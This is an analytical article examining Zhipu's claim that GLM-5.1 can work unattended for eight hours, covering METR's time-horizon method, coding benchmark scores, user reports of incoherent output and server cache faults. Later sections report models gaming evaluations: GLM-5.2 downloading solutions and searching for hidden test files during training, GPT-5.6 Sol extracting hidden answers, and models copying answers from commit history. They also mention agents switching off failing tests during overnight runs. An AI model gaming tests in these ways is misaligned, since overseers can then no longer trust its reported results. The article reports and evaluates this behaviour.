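The browser project shows that counting lines of code, a common way to make such an estimate, can badly overstate an agent's work by giving credit for unnecessary lines. The Software Improvement Group put FastRender's 3.16 million lines at roughly 110 person-years of work, or about 29,000 lines per person-year. Embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, then built a small browser with a single coding agent in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this browser took 20,000 lines and displayed pages. At the same rate,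 those lines would represent about eight months of work, and FastRender 158 times as much. FastRender attempted more, including its own JavaScript engine, but nothing in the demonstrations suggests that it was 158 times as useful.

To test Zhipu's estimate, someone would need the desktop's code and a list of what each application should do. Testers who had not seen the run could check each function as users would. Several teams of four web developers would then get the original prompt and a week, and judges would compare their desktops with GLM-5.1's without knowing who had built which. One team wouldn't be enough, since developers differ greatly in speed. It would be cheaper to pay a few developers to work until their desktops passed the same checks, and record their hours.

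The result would also depend on whether the developers could use coding agents, as many now do at work. Embedding-shapes built a browser in only three days with one agent and a person directing it. A developer who spent a day directing GLM-5.1 might well produce a better desktop than the model did alone overnight. That comparison would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to leave the model unattended.

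## What "eight hours" measures

GLM-5.1 spent eight hours on the desktop, took a little over 1,200 steps and, by Zhipu's estimate, did work that would take four developers a week. The first figure is run length, the clock time the agent keeps working. The second is the step or tool-call count, the number of actions it takes. The third is human time, how long a skilled person would need for the same task, which is a rough guide to the task's difficulty. Any of these can be large while another is small, though Zhipu's publicity treats all three as signs of one ability.

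Some invented variations on the address script show how much they can differ. The old script compares every pair of addresses, so a file with 38 times as many addresses takes about 1,440 times as long to process. It would run for eight hours on 760,000 addresses.

| Job, and how the agent does it | Run length | Tool calls | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates from 760,000 addresses by starting the old script and waiting | 8 hours | 1 | 20 minutes, using a hash table |
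| Cleans 1,700 small files, one call per file | 1 hour | 1,700 | 10 minutes, using a loop |
| Writes a program that matches misspelled addresses from ten countries | 40 minutes | 30 | 2 days |

The agent that waits for the old script runs longest because it chose the worst method. The agent that matches misspelled addresses has the shortest run, even though its job is by far the hardest.

Run length also depends on the hardware. If Zhipu's servers had generated text twice as fast, GLM-5.1 might have finished the same 1,200 steps in five hours, which would have made a less impressive headline even though the service was better.

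### The leaderboard and the 1,700 steps

Zhipu argues in *GLM-5.1 Open Source* that the industry should now measure how long a model can work. It says that, by the criteria of METR's leaderboard, GLM-5.1 is the only open-source model that can work continuously for eight hours, and one of the few models of any kind that can, along with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's leaderboard ranks models by their *time horizon*, the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate (METR, 2026). This is a length of human time, not of continuous work by the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the leaderboard, addresses whether the term means how long agents can act autonomously, and begins its answer with "No". METR (2026) put the same correction at the top of its list in a note on the measure's limitations, published in January 2026,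 three months before Zhipu's announcement.

METR measures serial work. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. If four developers could build the desktop together in a week, it would count as 40 hours at most, not 160. The 50 small applications would lower the figure further, since most of them hardly depend on one another. The database run is closer to serial work, because each improvement exposed the next bottleneck.

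Lou's step count, from about 20 for agents at the end of 2025 to 1,700 for GLM-5.1, is harder to interpret. It matches none of the demonstrations. Suppose a run fails as soon as one step goes wrong. An even chance of finishing would then require these success rates per step:

20 steps: 0.5^(1 ÷ 20) ≈ 96.6%

1,700 steps: 0.5^(1 ÷ 1,700) ≈ 99.96%

An agent can repair a broken draft and carry on. Without that ability, the failure rate per step would have had to fall more than 80-fold in a few months, and nothing suggests that it did. A high step count therefore partly reflects how many mistakes an agent makes and recovers from.

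The starting figure of 20 also looks too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that Claude Opus 4.5, which led on METR's software tasks in January, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take an engineer around five hours. An agent could hardly complete many of those tasks in 20 tool calls.

Lou also wrote, in the post that VentureBeat quotes, that "autonomous work time may be the most important curve after scaling laws". Scaling laws describe how models improve with more computing power and data. Lou may be right, but METR's curve does not measure autonomous work time.

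### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version in use when GLM-5.1 came out had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program could check.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2, 4 and 8 hours count as 4 hours. When there are no reliable times, an expert estimates one. The professionals are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

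The model then attempts every task about six times, in a harness that limits tokens and time. Each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and METR counts those as failures.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that the chance of success falls as human time rises, in the shape of a logistic curve, which is a flattened S:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H ÷ T)))

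T is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's time horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm counts how many times T must double to reach H, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen. Fitting the curve means finding the H and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the fit.

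When T equals the time horizon, H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent.

Take a model with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The slope is only illustrative. A two-hour task is two doublings short of eight hours, so

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 77%

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
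| 32 hours | 23% |

This model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1 hour 37 minutes or less. If a programmer gave it a day's work before going to bed, the work would be unfinished or wrong about half the time. The model might also stop well before midnight, since METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks, and the outcome of a single task is often much more predictable. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always passed about a third of tasks near that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning such an agent would help only with the mixed ones.

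### How exact an eight-hour horizon could be

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on the leaderboard, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says not to take the number literally. The suite had few tasks long enough to be hard for the model, and for many of the longest tasks, the time a human would need was only estimated.

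METR's note on modelling choices (2026) shows how sensitive the figure is to the choice of tasks. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is below the eight hours that Zhipu credits to both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1. Almost all of the difference comes from five public tasks in which the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

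Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An eight-hour horizon could then be anything from 3.5 to 18 hours. The doubling rate hardly changed in the same analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's estimated horizon.

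METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder reported, and none exceeds 30 hours. The 23 per cent for a 32-hour task in the example is therefore an extrapolation.

Difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily with each doubling. If Zhipu's progression from 3 minutes to 30 minutes to 8 hours were read as time horizons, the first jump would be a small achievement and the second a very large one.

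### No published horizon for GLM-5.1

METR's leaderboard had no GLM model when Zhipu made its claim, and the page's list of updates still had none in August 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest results, which use an expanded set of tasks. Press accounts of these results name models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Zhipu. Nobody else seems to have used METR's method to produce a figure for GLM-5.1 or its successors.

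The lack of a METR figure for GLM-5.1 isn't evidence against the model, because METR has limited capacity and skips some major releases. In August it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a figure. To measure an open-weight model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and, because most of the tasks are secret, keeps no data.

That secrecy makes Zhipu's phrase about "the same evaluation criteria" hard to understand. Zhipu couldn't have run the full suite without METR's help. It could have run the 34 public tasks, but the announcement gives no success rates or fitted curve, and the Opus 4.6 result shows how misleading those tasks can be. More likely, Zhipu compared Opus 4.6's horizon of more than eight hours, which measures how long tasks take humans, with the eight hours GLM-5.1 had worked.

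An eight-hour horizon would also have been a large jump for open models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists METR's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model from November 2025, as 54 minutes. GLM-5.1 came out five months later. Frontier horizons were doubling about every four months, and at that rate 54 minutes would have grown to a little over two hours. Eight hours is almost nine times the Kimi figure. Opus 4.6 had more than double the horizon of Opus 4.5 after only two and a half months, so a jump like that is possible, but it would need evidence.

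The leading closed models have since moved well past eight hours:

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open weights) | November 2025 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Above 16 hours, no exact figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |
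| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, expanded tasks | About a working week |

The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information and adds that most human times in the expanded suite are estimates. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how cheating is counted. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, by counting these attempts as failures. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

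Programmers couldn't rely on even a well-measured horizon to decide how long a job to leave with the model. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Faisal reports that the author Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes for real tasks at 80 per cent success. Estimates based on METR's chart were more than 30 times higher.

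### Measuring effective working time

Zhipu has a reasonable case for wanting a different measure. A task like "Make this database as fast as you can" has no defined end point, so it has no human completion time. METR can include such a task only by setting a pass mark. An agent that stops at the mark after an hour then gets the same result as one that keeps working and doubles the speed by morning, even though the difference matters a lot to the database's owner. Most of METR's tasks were not designed to measure that kind of open-ended improvement.

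METR's November update adds more open-ended work, mainly to test judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This work is closer to GLM-5.1's desktop task, where the model had to decide what was worth building, than to its database task.

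Zhipu's own term, "effective working duration", names something useful, but Zhipu gives no rule for calculating it. One possible definition is the time until another hour of work stops raising the typical score by some margin, with the margin fixed before the run. Suppose ten runs on the same task have these median scores:

| Hours worked | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 50 | 62 | 70 | 73 | 73.5 |

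The agent gains 1.5 points an hour between hours four and six, and 0.25 over the last two hours. With a margin of one point an hour, its effective working time is six hours, although every run lasted eight.

This number would be misleading without the scores. A stronger model might reach 73 in the first hour and then have no room to improve, so its effective working time would be one hour. GLM-5.1's late switch to clusters in the database run raises the same problem, because a slow start leaves more to improve later.

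In a sound test, evaluators would therefore save the agent's work at fixed times and score every version afterwards, using tests the agent had never seen. They would report all the runs, including those that crashed or got worse, because Zhipu's single desktop run isn't enough to tell how often eight hours of work end well. They would record the time the agent spent waiting for programs separately from the time it spent working, along with tokens, cost and the harness's messages. They would also need to check for cheating, which affected the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu's kernel comparison already included some of these measures, and later studies have varied run length directly.

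A test with human experts would connect effective working time with METR's measure. The experts would start from the same code and work for several days, with their versions saved and scored in the same way. If they typically needed twelve hours to reach the speed that GLM-5.1 reached in eight, the run would have replaced about twelve hours of human work, and Zhipu could reasonably compare that number with METR's.

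## Benchmark scores, outside tests and user reports

GLM-5.1's best-known score came from a test of separate, fairly small changes to existing software. Its results on tests that last for hours were much worse. Zhipu published those two months later, in a table released with GLM-5.2.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent receives the code of a real software project and a description of something to fix or add. It passes if its changes satisfy new tests that it hasn't seen and don't break the old ones. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tracks models on the test.)

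Zhipu reported 58.4 per cent for GLM-5.1, 57.7 for GPT-5.4, 57.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it used the public set, GLM-5.1 solved about 427 tasks, five more than GPT-5.4 and eight more than Opus. With another 731 tasks of the same kind, a score like this would typically move by

√(0.584 × 0.416 ÷ 731) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

so the top three were practically level. That was a very good result for a model that anyone could download, but it has little to do with working for eight hours. Every task starts afresh, and the agent can stop as soon as its fix works. It never has to notice a plateau, or remember in the evening what it ruled out in the morning.

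Two audits found faulty tasks in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 of them broken. Experienced software engineers reviewed the same tasks separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, sometimes because a test required the exact class name used in the original solution.

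The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description called for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

The best models reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks, even though strict tests like this one should hold scores down. OpenAI's agents considered only 531 tasks sound, so if they were right, the best model passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed up to 30 of these because their tests let incomplete work through. For the other 26 or more, the model met a requirement that the description left out or got wrong, either by a lucky guess or because it had seen the original solution. Some models had certainly seen solutions, and in June the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because models were copying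 the answer from the project's commit history.

Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhipu's June table lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but Artificial Analysis had measured it at 31 using OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That gap of almost 28 points makes GLM-5.1's 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 too small to be meaningful.

Zhipu also advertised a combined coding score of 54.9, which *Z.AI Gears GLM-5.1 for Long-Running Agentic Work* describes as drawing on SWE-Bench Pro, NL2Repo and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. If it is a plain average, GLM-5.1 scored about 63.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhipu's later documents give different scores for GLM-5.1 on the updated version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists 62.0, while the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists 63.5, which may be the older score carried over. The card also lists 69 for GLM-5.1 with the best reported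 harness, so changing the harness raised the score by more than five points.

### A library from nothing and a year of vending

NL2Repo is closer to the desktop task. The agent starts with an empty folder and a written description of a Python library and has to write the whole library, including the structure of the code. The score is the average share of the original project's tests that the agent's code passes. GLM-5.1 scored 42.7 and Opus 4.6 scored 49.8.

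An agent could cheat by downloading the finished library, so Zhipu used fixed rules and a second language model to catch forbidden downloads when it tested GLM-5.2. The task is easier than building the desktop because its description tells the agent what to build, while GLM-5.1 had to decide for itself what a good desktop needed. The seven-point gap behind Opus on this easier kind of task is therefore not encouraging for the harder kind.

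In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the account balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. GLM-5.1 finished with $5,634, which is 27 per cent more than GLM-5's $4,432 but less than Opus 4.6's $8,018. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports a leaderboard score of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus.

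A Vending-Bench 2 run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, several times the number of steps in the desktop run. The benchmark is therefore some of the better evidence that GLM-5.1 can keep its work coherent over thousands of steps, and does so better than GLM-5. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can change strategy, because running a shop hardly requires that.

The benchmark also trims the history to 69,000 tokens, about a third of GLM-5.1's context window. Every model therefore has to rely on its notes and reminders, and Opus didn't win by having a larger window. The limit keeps the history well under 100,000 tokens, above which some users found GLM-5.1's output incoherent.

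### GLM-5.1 on the longest tests

Three benchmarks in Zhipu's June table come much closer to testing the eight-hour claim. *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the model's announcement, describes them. FrontierSWE consists of open-ended technical projects that take hours to tens of hours. In PostTrainBench, the agent gets an H100 GPU and tries to improve small language models by further training. SWE-Marathon's tasks include building compilers, optimising GPU kernels and developing complete online services.

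The company Proximal ran FrontierSWE, Abundant AI ran SWE-Marathon, and PostTrainBench's own team ran PostTrainBench. Zhipu tested its models itself on the other benchmarks in the table below. It allowed up to two hours per task on DeepSWE and up to six on ProgramBench, both of which are programming tests.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
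| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.4 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| NL2Repo | 42.7 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 50.7 | 69.7 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 46.2 | 10 | 70 | 58 |
| ProgramBench | 50.9 | 63.7 | 39.5 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| FrontierSWE | 30.5 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| PostTrainBench | 20.1 | 34.3 | 21.6 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are newer than GLM-5.1, so the fairer comparison is with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zhipu had already used in April. GLM-5.1 beat Gemini on the first four tests and lost to it on the last three. This may be because GLM-5.1 is worse at very long work than its ordinary coding scores suggest, or because Zhipu's own set-up suited its model better. On DeepSWE, at least, Zhipu seems to have treated Gemini fairly. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* gives the benchmark makers' own score for Gemini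 as 12 per cent, give or take two. GLM-5.1's win on ProgramBench, which had a limit of six hours and 2,000 turns, complicates the first explanation, though many of those attempts may have finished early.

The score of 1.0 on SWE-Marathon undermines Zhipu's claim more than any other number. Zhipu had chosen to demonstrate GLM-5.1 on work such as optimising kernels and building a large application, and the model almost always failed when outsiders set similar tasks. Those failures fall short of Zhipu's own standard of "complete, engineering-grade results", though the benchmark is hard for every model, and a model can do hours of useful work on a compiler and still fail the final tests.

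The table also shows that SWE-Bench Pro is a poor measure of performance on long tasks. GLM-5.2 scored only 3.7 points higher than GLM-5.1 on it, but 43.9 points higher on FrontierSWE. Some of the larger gain probably comes from the context window, since the model card gives a context length of a million tokens for the three outside tests and GLM-5.1 can hold only a fifth of that. The rest would have to come from training, so GLM-5.1 had plenty of room to improve at the long autonomous work Zhipu advertised.

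FrontierSWE's June figures are "dominance" scores, which, as the name suggests, seem to rank models against one another, so GLM-5.2's 74.4 doesn't mean that it completed 74.4 per cent of the projects. The benchmark has since changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September version, which has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, or training a model to forecast the weather. Each model gets up to 20 hours per task and five attempts, and each attempt receives a score from 0 to 100 per cent. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five, the average cost and the average clock time, which covers most of what Zhipu left out of its account of the desktop.

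Claude Fable 5 has also taken first place on FrontierSWE. The benchmark's makers, who ran the test, wrote that on many tasks the model "works productively for close to 20 hours", in a post reproduced by Backlist, a digest of posts on X. Zhipu made a similar claim of eight hours for GLM-5.1, but it was describing its own model.

### Artificial Analysis, Arena and Gertlabs

GLM-5.1 did better in the best-known outside rankings, mostly because they measure something else. Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of economically useful tasks into its Intelligence Index. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* reports that GLM-5.1 scored 51 points in April, the highest of any open-weight model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 shared first place with 57, and Opus 4.6 had 53. The index also covers general reasoning, where GLM-5.1 was clearly weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,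 it got 86.2 per cent right, against 94.3 per cent for Gemini.

The index gets harder over time, so scores from different months can't be compared. GLM-5.2 also scored 51 in June, but on what must have been a harder version, because The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* says the same index confirmed its gains over GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1's weights had not changed, but its score on version 4.3 is 26.1, according to Doubleword, which hosted the model until 30 October and now recommends GLM-5.3.

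Arena's code ranking relies on people, who compare the work of two models without knowing which is which. Within days of its release, GLM-5.1 was third with a rating of 1,530, behind two settings of Opus 4.6 at 1,542 and 1,548. If Arena's ratings work like those in chess, GLM-5.1 should win this share of comparisons with the higher-rated setting:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(18 ÷ 400)) ≈ 47%

Voters liked GLM-5.1's work almost as much as Opus's, but they were judging what they could see after a short wait. They wouldn't sit through an eight-hour run or read the code afterwards.

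Gertlabs, a small benchmarking site, tests models on both one-shot work, where the model answers once, and agentic work, where it uses tools over many turns. In a Hacker News comment the day after the release, Gertlabs wrote that GLM-5.1 was competitive with the frontier models on both, but that, "contrary to the model card", its one-shot work was more impressive. The comment gave no figures, and Gertlabs was still collecting samples.

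Gertlabs suspected two causes. One was context rot, a decline in quality as the context window fills up. The other was that Zhipu had trained the model too heavily on standard tools, so it adapted badly to the custom, changing tools in Gertlabs's harness. If the second guess is right, GLM-5.1 should do better in Claude Code or OpenCode than in a custom harness. Most people use those two, so this would be a modest drawback in practice. It would matter more for Zhipu's claim to have taught the model a general skill of revising its strategy.

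### Gibberish after 100,000 tokens

Programmers who used GLM-5.1 gave mixed reports. One wrote in the Hacker News discussion that it produced much better TypeScript than Opus or Codex but sometimes became incoherent in longer sessions, though they had also taken several sessions past 200,000 tokens without trouble. Another used it in place of GPT-5.4 for a few days and found it worked smoothly. A third planned to cancel a competing subscription.

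Users' complaints about GLM-5.1 were unusually specific. One OpenCode user reported "a high chance" of gibberish beyond 128,000 tokens until the harness compacted the history. Other subscribers put the threshold at about 100,000, or for a time at little more than 60,000. Someone on the cheapest plan said the model went in circles, reversed its own decisions and inserted Chinese characters into its output. These are anecdotes from people who happened to post, several within hours of the release, and nobody counted the sessions that went well. But so many similar reports probably had a real cause.

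There are at least three possible causes. The model might handle long contexts badly, the servers might corrupt its input, or the provider might be running a quantized copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The subscriber who reported Chinese characters guessed that quantization was to blame.

Zhipu found faults in its servers and explained them in a post called "Scaling Pain", which traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates to 30 April. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* says that users of the GLM-5 series had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. Zhipu's engineers couldn't reproduce these errors on an ordinary set-up. The errors appeared only when the engineers imitated the real service and increased the load, and then in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

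The main fault was in the KV cache, the memory where a server keeps its intermediate results for text the model has already read. Zhipu uses separate groups of machines to read prompts and to generate answers. If a request ended early, the generating machine could reassign that request's cache slot to another request while the reading machine was still writing the old data into it. The model would then continue from a mixture of data from both requests. A second fault let the model start calculating before all of its stored data had arrived. Zhipu fixed both faults by making the machines wait for each other.

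Zhipu also found a way to detect the damaged output. To save time, a small component predicts the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model rejects almost all of these predictions when the output turns to gibberish and accepts almost all of them when it is stuck repeating itself, so Zhipu now stops a response if the acceptance rate gets too low or too high.

A fault in 4 of every 10,000 requests hardly matters in a chat, but long runs make a great many requests. If each tool call needs one request and the faults strike independently, the chance of at least one is:

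| Requests | Chance of at least one corrupted response |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,200 (about the desktop run) | 38% |
| 6,000 (about the database run) | 91% |

A good harness would discard most of these, because garbled code doesn't compile. A corrupted line in the agent's notes is more dangerous, since the agent may rely on it for hours.

The faults don't fully explain the complaints. Errors this rare should look scattered, but users described output that usually went wrong past a certain length. Longer histories do put more strain on the cache, and once the history contains gibberish, the model may continue in the same style until compaction removes it. Even so, "a high chance" is much higher than 4 in 10,000. One subscriber suspected the servers because they remembered the model being stable over its whole context window at launch. The Hacker News complaints date from the launch itself,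 which doesn't fit that memory well, though server load may have affected some subscribers more than others.

Because GLM-5.1's weights are open, someone with enough GPUs could test whether the model itself causes these failures. They could cut failed sessions at 60,000, 100,000 and 150,000 tokens and have the full-precision model continue each one on a lightly used server. If it stays coherent, the model isn't at fault. Repeating the test with compressed copies would show how much compression contributes. Many people who run GLM-5.1 at home will have a compressed copy, because a four-bit version takes up 361 gigabytes instead of 1.51 terabytes, so their copies might fail even if the full model doesn't.

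### GLM-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4

Zhipu addressed the problem of long sessions more directly with GLM-5.2. It gave the model a million-token context window and trained it at that length on large programming projects, automated research and performance optimisation. Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement that a million tokens is "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable". GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with the 62.0 listed for GLM-5.1 on the repository page. It scored almost as high as Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, but only half as high on SWE-Marathon. On NL2Repo, it was still slightly below Opus 4.6's result from April.

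The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis found GLM-5.2 used far more tokens than other open models. Its highest effort setting uses many more tokens than the second-highest but scores only slightly better, so the second-highest might be the better choice for a user who leaves it running overnight.

SemiAnalysis quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3, a successor from August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that includes reinforcement learning. This fits the guess that GLM-5.1 also got its persistence from training on top of an unchanged architecture.

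GLM-5.4, from November, does change the architecture to what Zhipu calls a Loop Transformer, which is unrelated to the loop of testing and revising. Faisal (2026), in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision*, explains that the model runs 28 of its layers a second time for each token. This adds computation without adding to the model's roughly 750 billion parameters. According to 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, Zhipu says the model is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters.

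There was little evidence for that comparison at launch. 송 (2026) pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the only figures Zhipu had published were for a 30-billion-parameter model. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 compared GLM-5.4 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on creative work in *实测GLM-5.4*, and its reviewer preferred GLM-5.4's night-time city scene, layout of game controls and video effects. These were one reviewer's preferences on a few tasks, none of which required the model to work overnight.

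For a task like the desktop, GLM-5.4's vision may matter more than its extra computation, because the model can check screenshots of its own work if the harness sends them.

### Safety during unattended work

Nobody seems to have published a safety evaluation of long unattended work by GLM-5.1 or its successors. Zhipu plans to release GLM-5.4's weights after a safety check, according to 송. A check limited to single harmful requests would miss most of what can go wrong in an overnight run, such as an agent deleting files that seem unnecessary or switching off a test that keeps failing.

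On CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, Zhipu reported 68.7 for GLM-5.1, 66.6 for Opus 4.6 and 66.3 for GPT-5.4. The Decoder notes Zhipu's caveat that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused some of the tasks for safety reasons, which probably lowered their scores. Zhipu had not published how GLM-5.1 behaves unsupervised, an omission made more awkward because it was offering a model with considerable cybersecurity skill to anyone who wanted to leave it running for eight hours.

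The closest evidence is Zhipu's account of how GLM-5.2 cheated during training. The model downloaded solutions, searched the file system for hidden test files, and wrote scripts that used what it found. On a programmer's computer, the same behavior could lead an agent to open a password file because a test needed a password. Zhipu's filter blocked such tool calls during training, but people who download the weights have no such filter unless they build one into their harness.

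A useful evaluation would place temptations like these at different points in a long task, such as the first hour and the seventh. If the agent oversteps more often late in the run, after its harness has summarised the original instructions several times, then short safety tests underestimate the risk of letting it run unsupervised.

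## Studies of whether longer runs help

Zhipu chose the tasks and harnesses for all three of its demonstrations. In July 2026, ByteDance researchers published a much larger test of long runs by five models, including GLM-5.1.

### GLM-5.1 over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set 134 tasks and scheduled three twelve-hour runs per model on each, or about 4,800 hours for GLM-5.1 alone. The tasks include writing a compiler, reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data and writing proofs that a computer can check. In one task, which resembles Zhipu's database demonstration, the agent replaces a full scan with approximate search and tries to answer more queries per second without letting recall fall below a set minimum.

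GLM-5.1 worked in Claude Code, which compacted the model's history at 200,000 tokens. The agents could submit work to hidden tests many times during a run. The table shows the best score so far on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over all tasks.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
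| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

This is good outside evidence that GLM-5.1 keeps improving as it works longer. It gained 2.5 points between hours eight and twelve, more than any other model. Over the last ten hours its score rose by 44 per cent, while the others' rose by 32 or 33. Its score rose by about 4.5 points each time its working time doubled, whether from two hours to four, four to eight or six to twelve. If this pattern continued, the next 4.5 points would take another twelve hours.

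GLM-5.1 still got less done than Opus 4.8, which scored higher in the table after two hours than GLM-5.1 did after twelve. Effective working time doesn't reflect this difference. With a margin of one point an hour, it is eight hours for GLM-5.1 and only six for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The eight hours match Zhipu's figure by coincidence, because a margin of half a point an hour gives all three models ten hours.

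The harness also prevented agents from stopping early and resumed them after most crashes, so the twelve-hour duration doesn't show whether GLM-5.1 would have kept working on its own. Only the rising scores are evidence that the longer runs helped.

Averaged over many tasks, the scores follow a smooth curve:

score after t hours = ceiling ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)^b)

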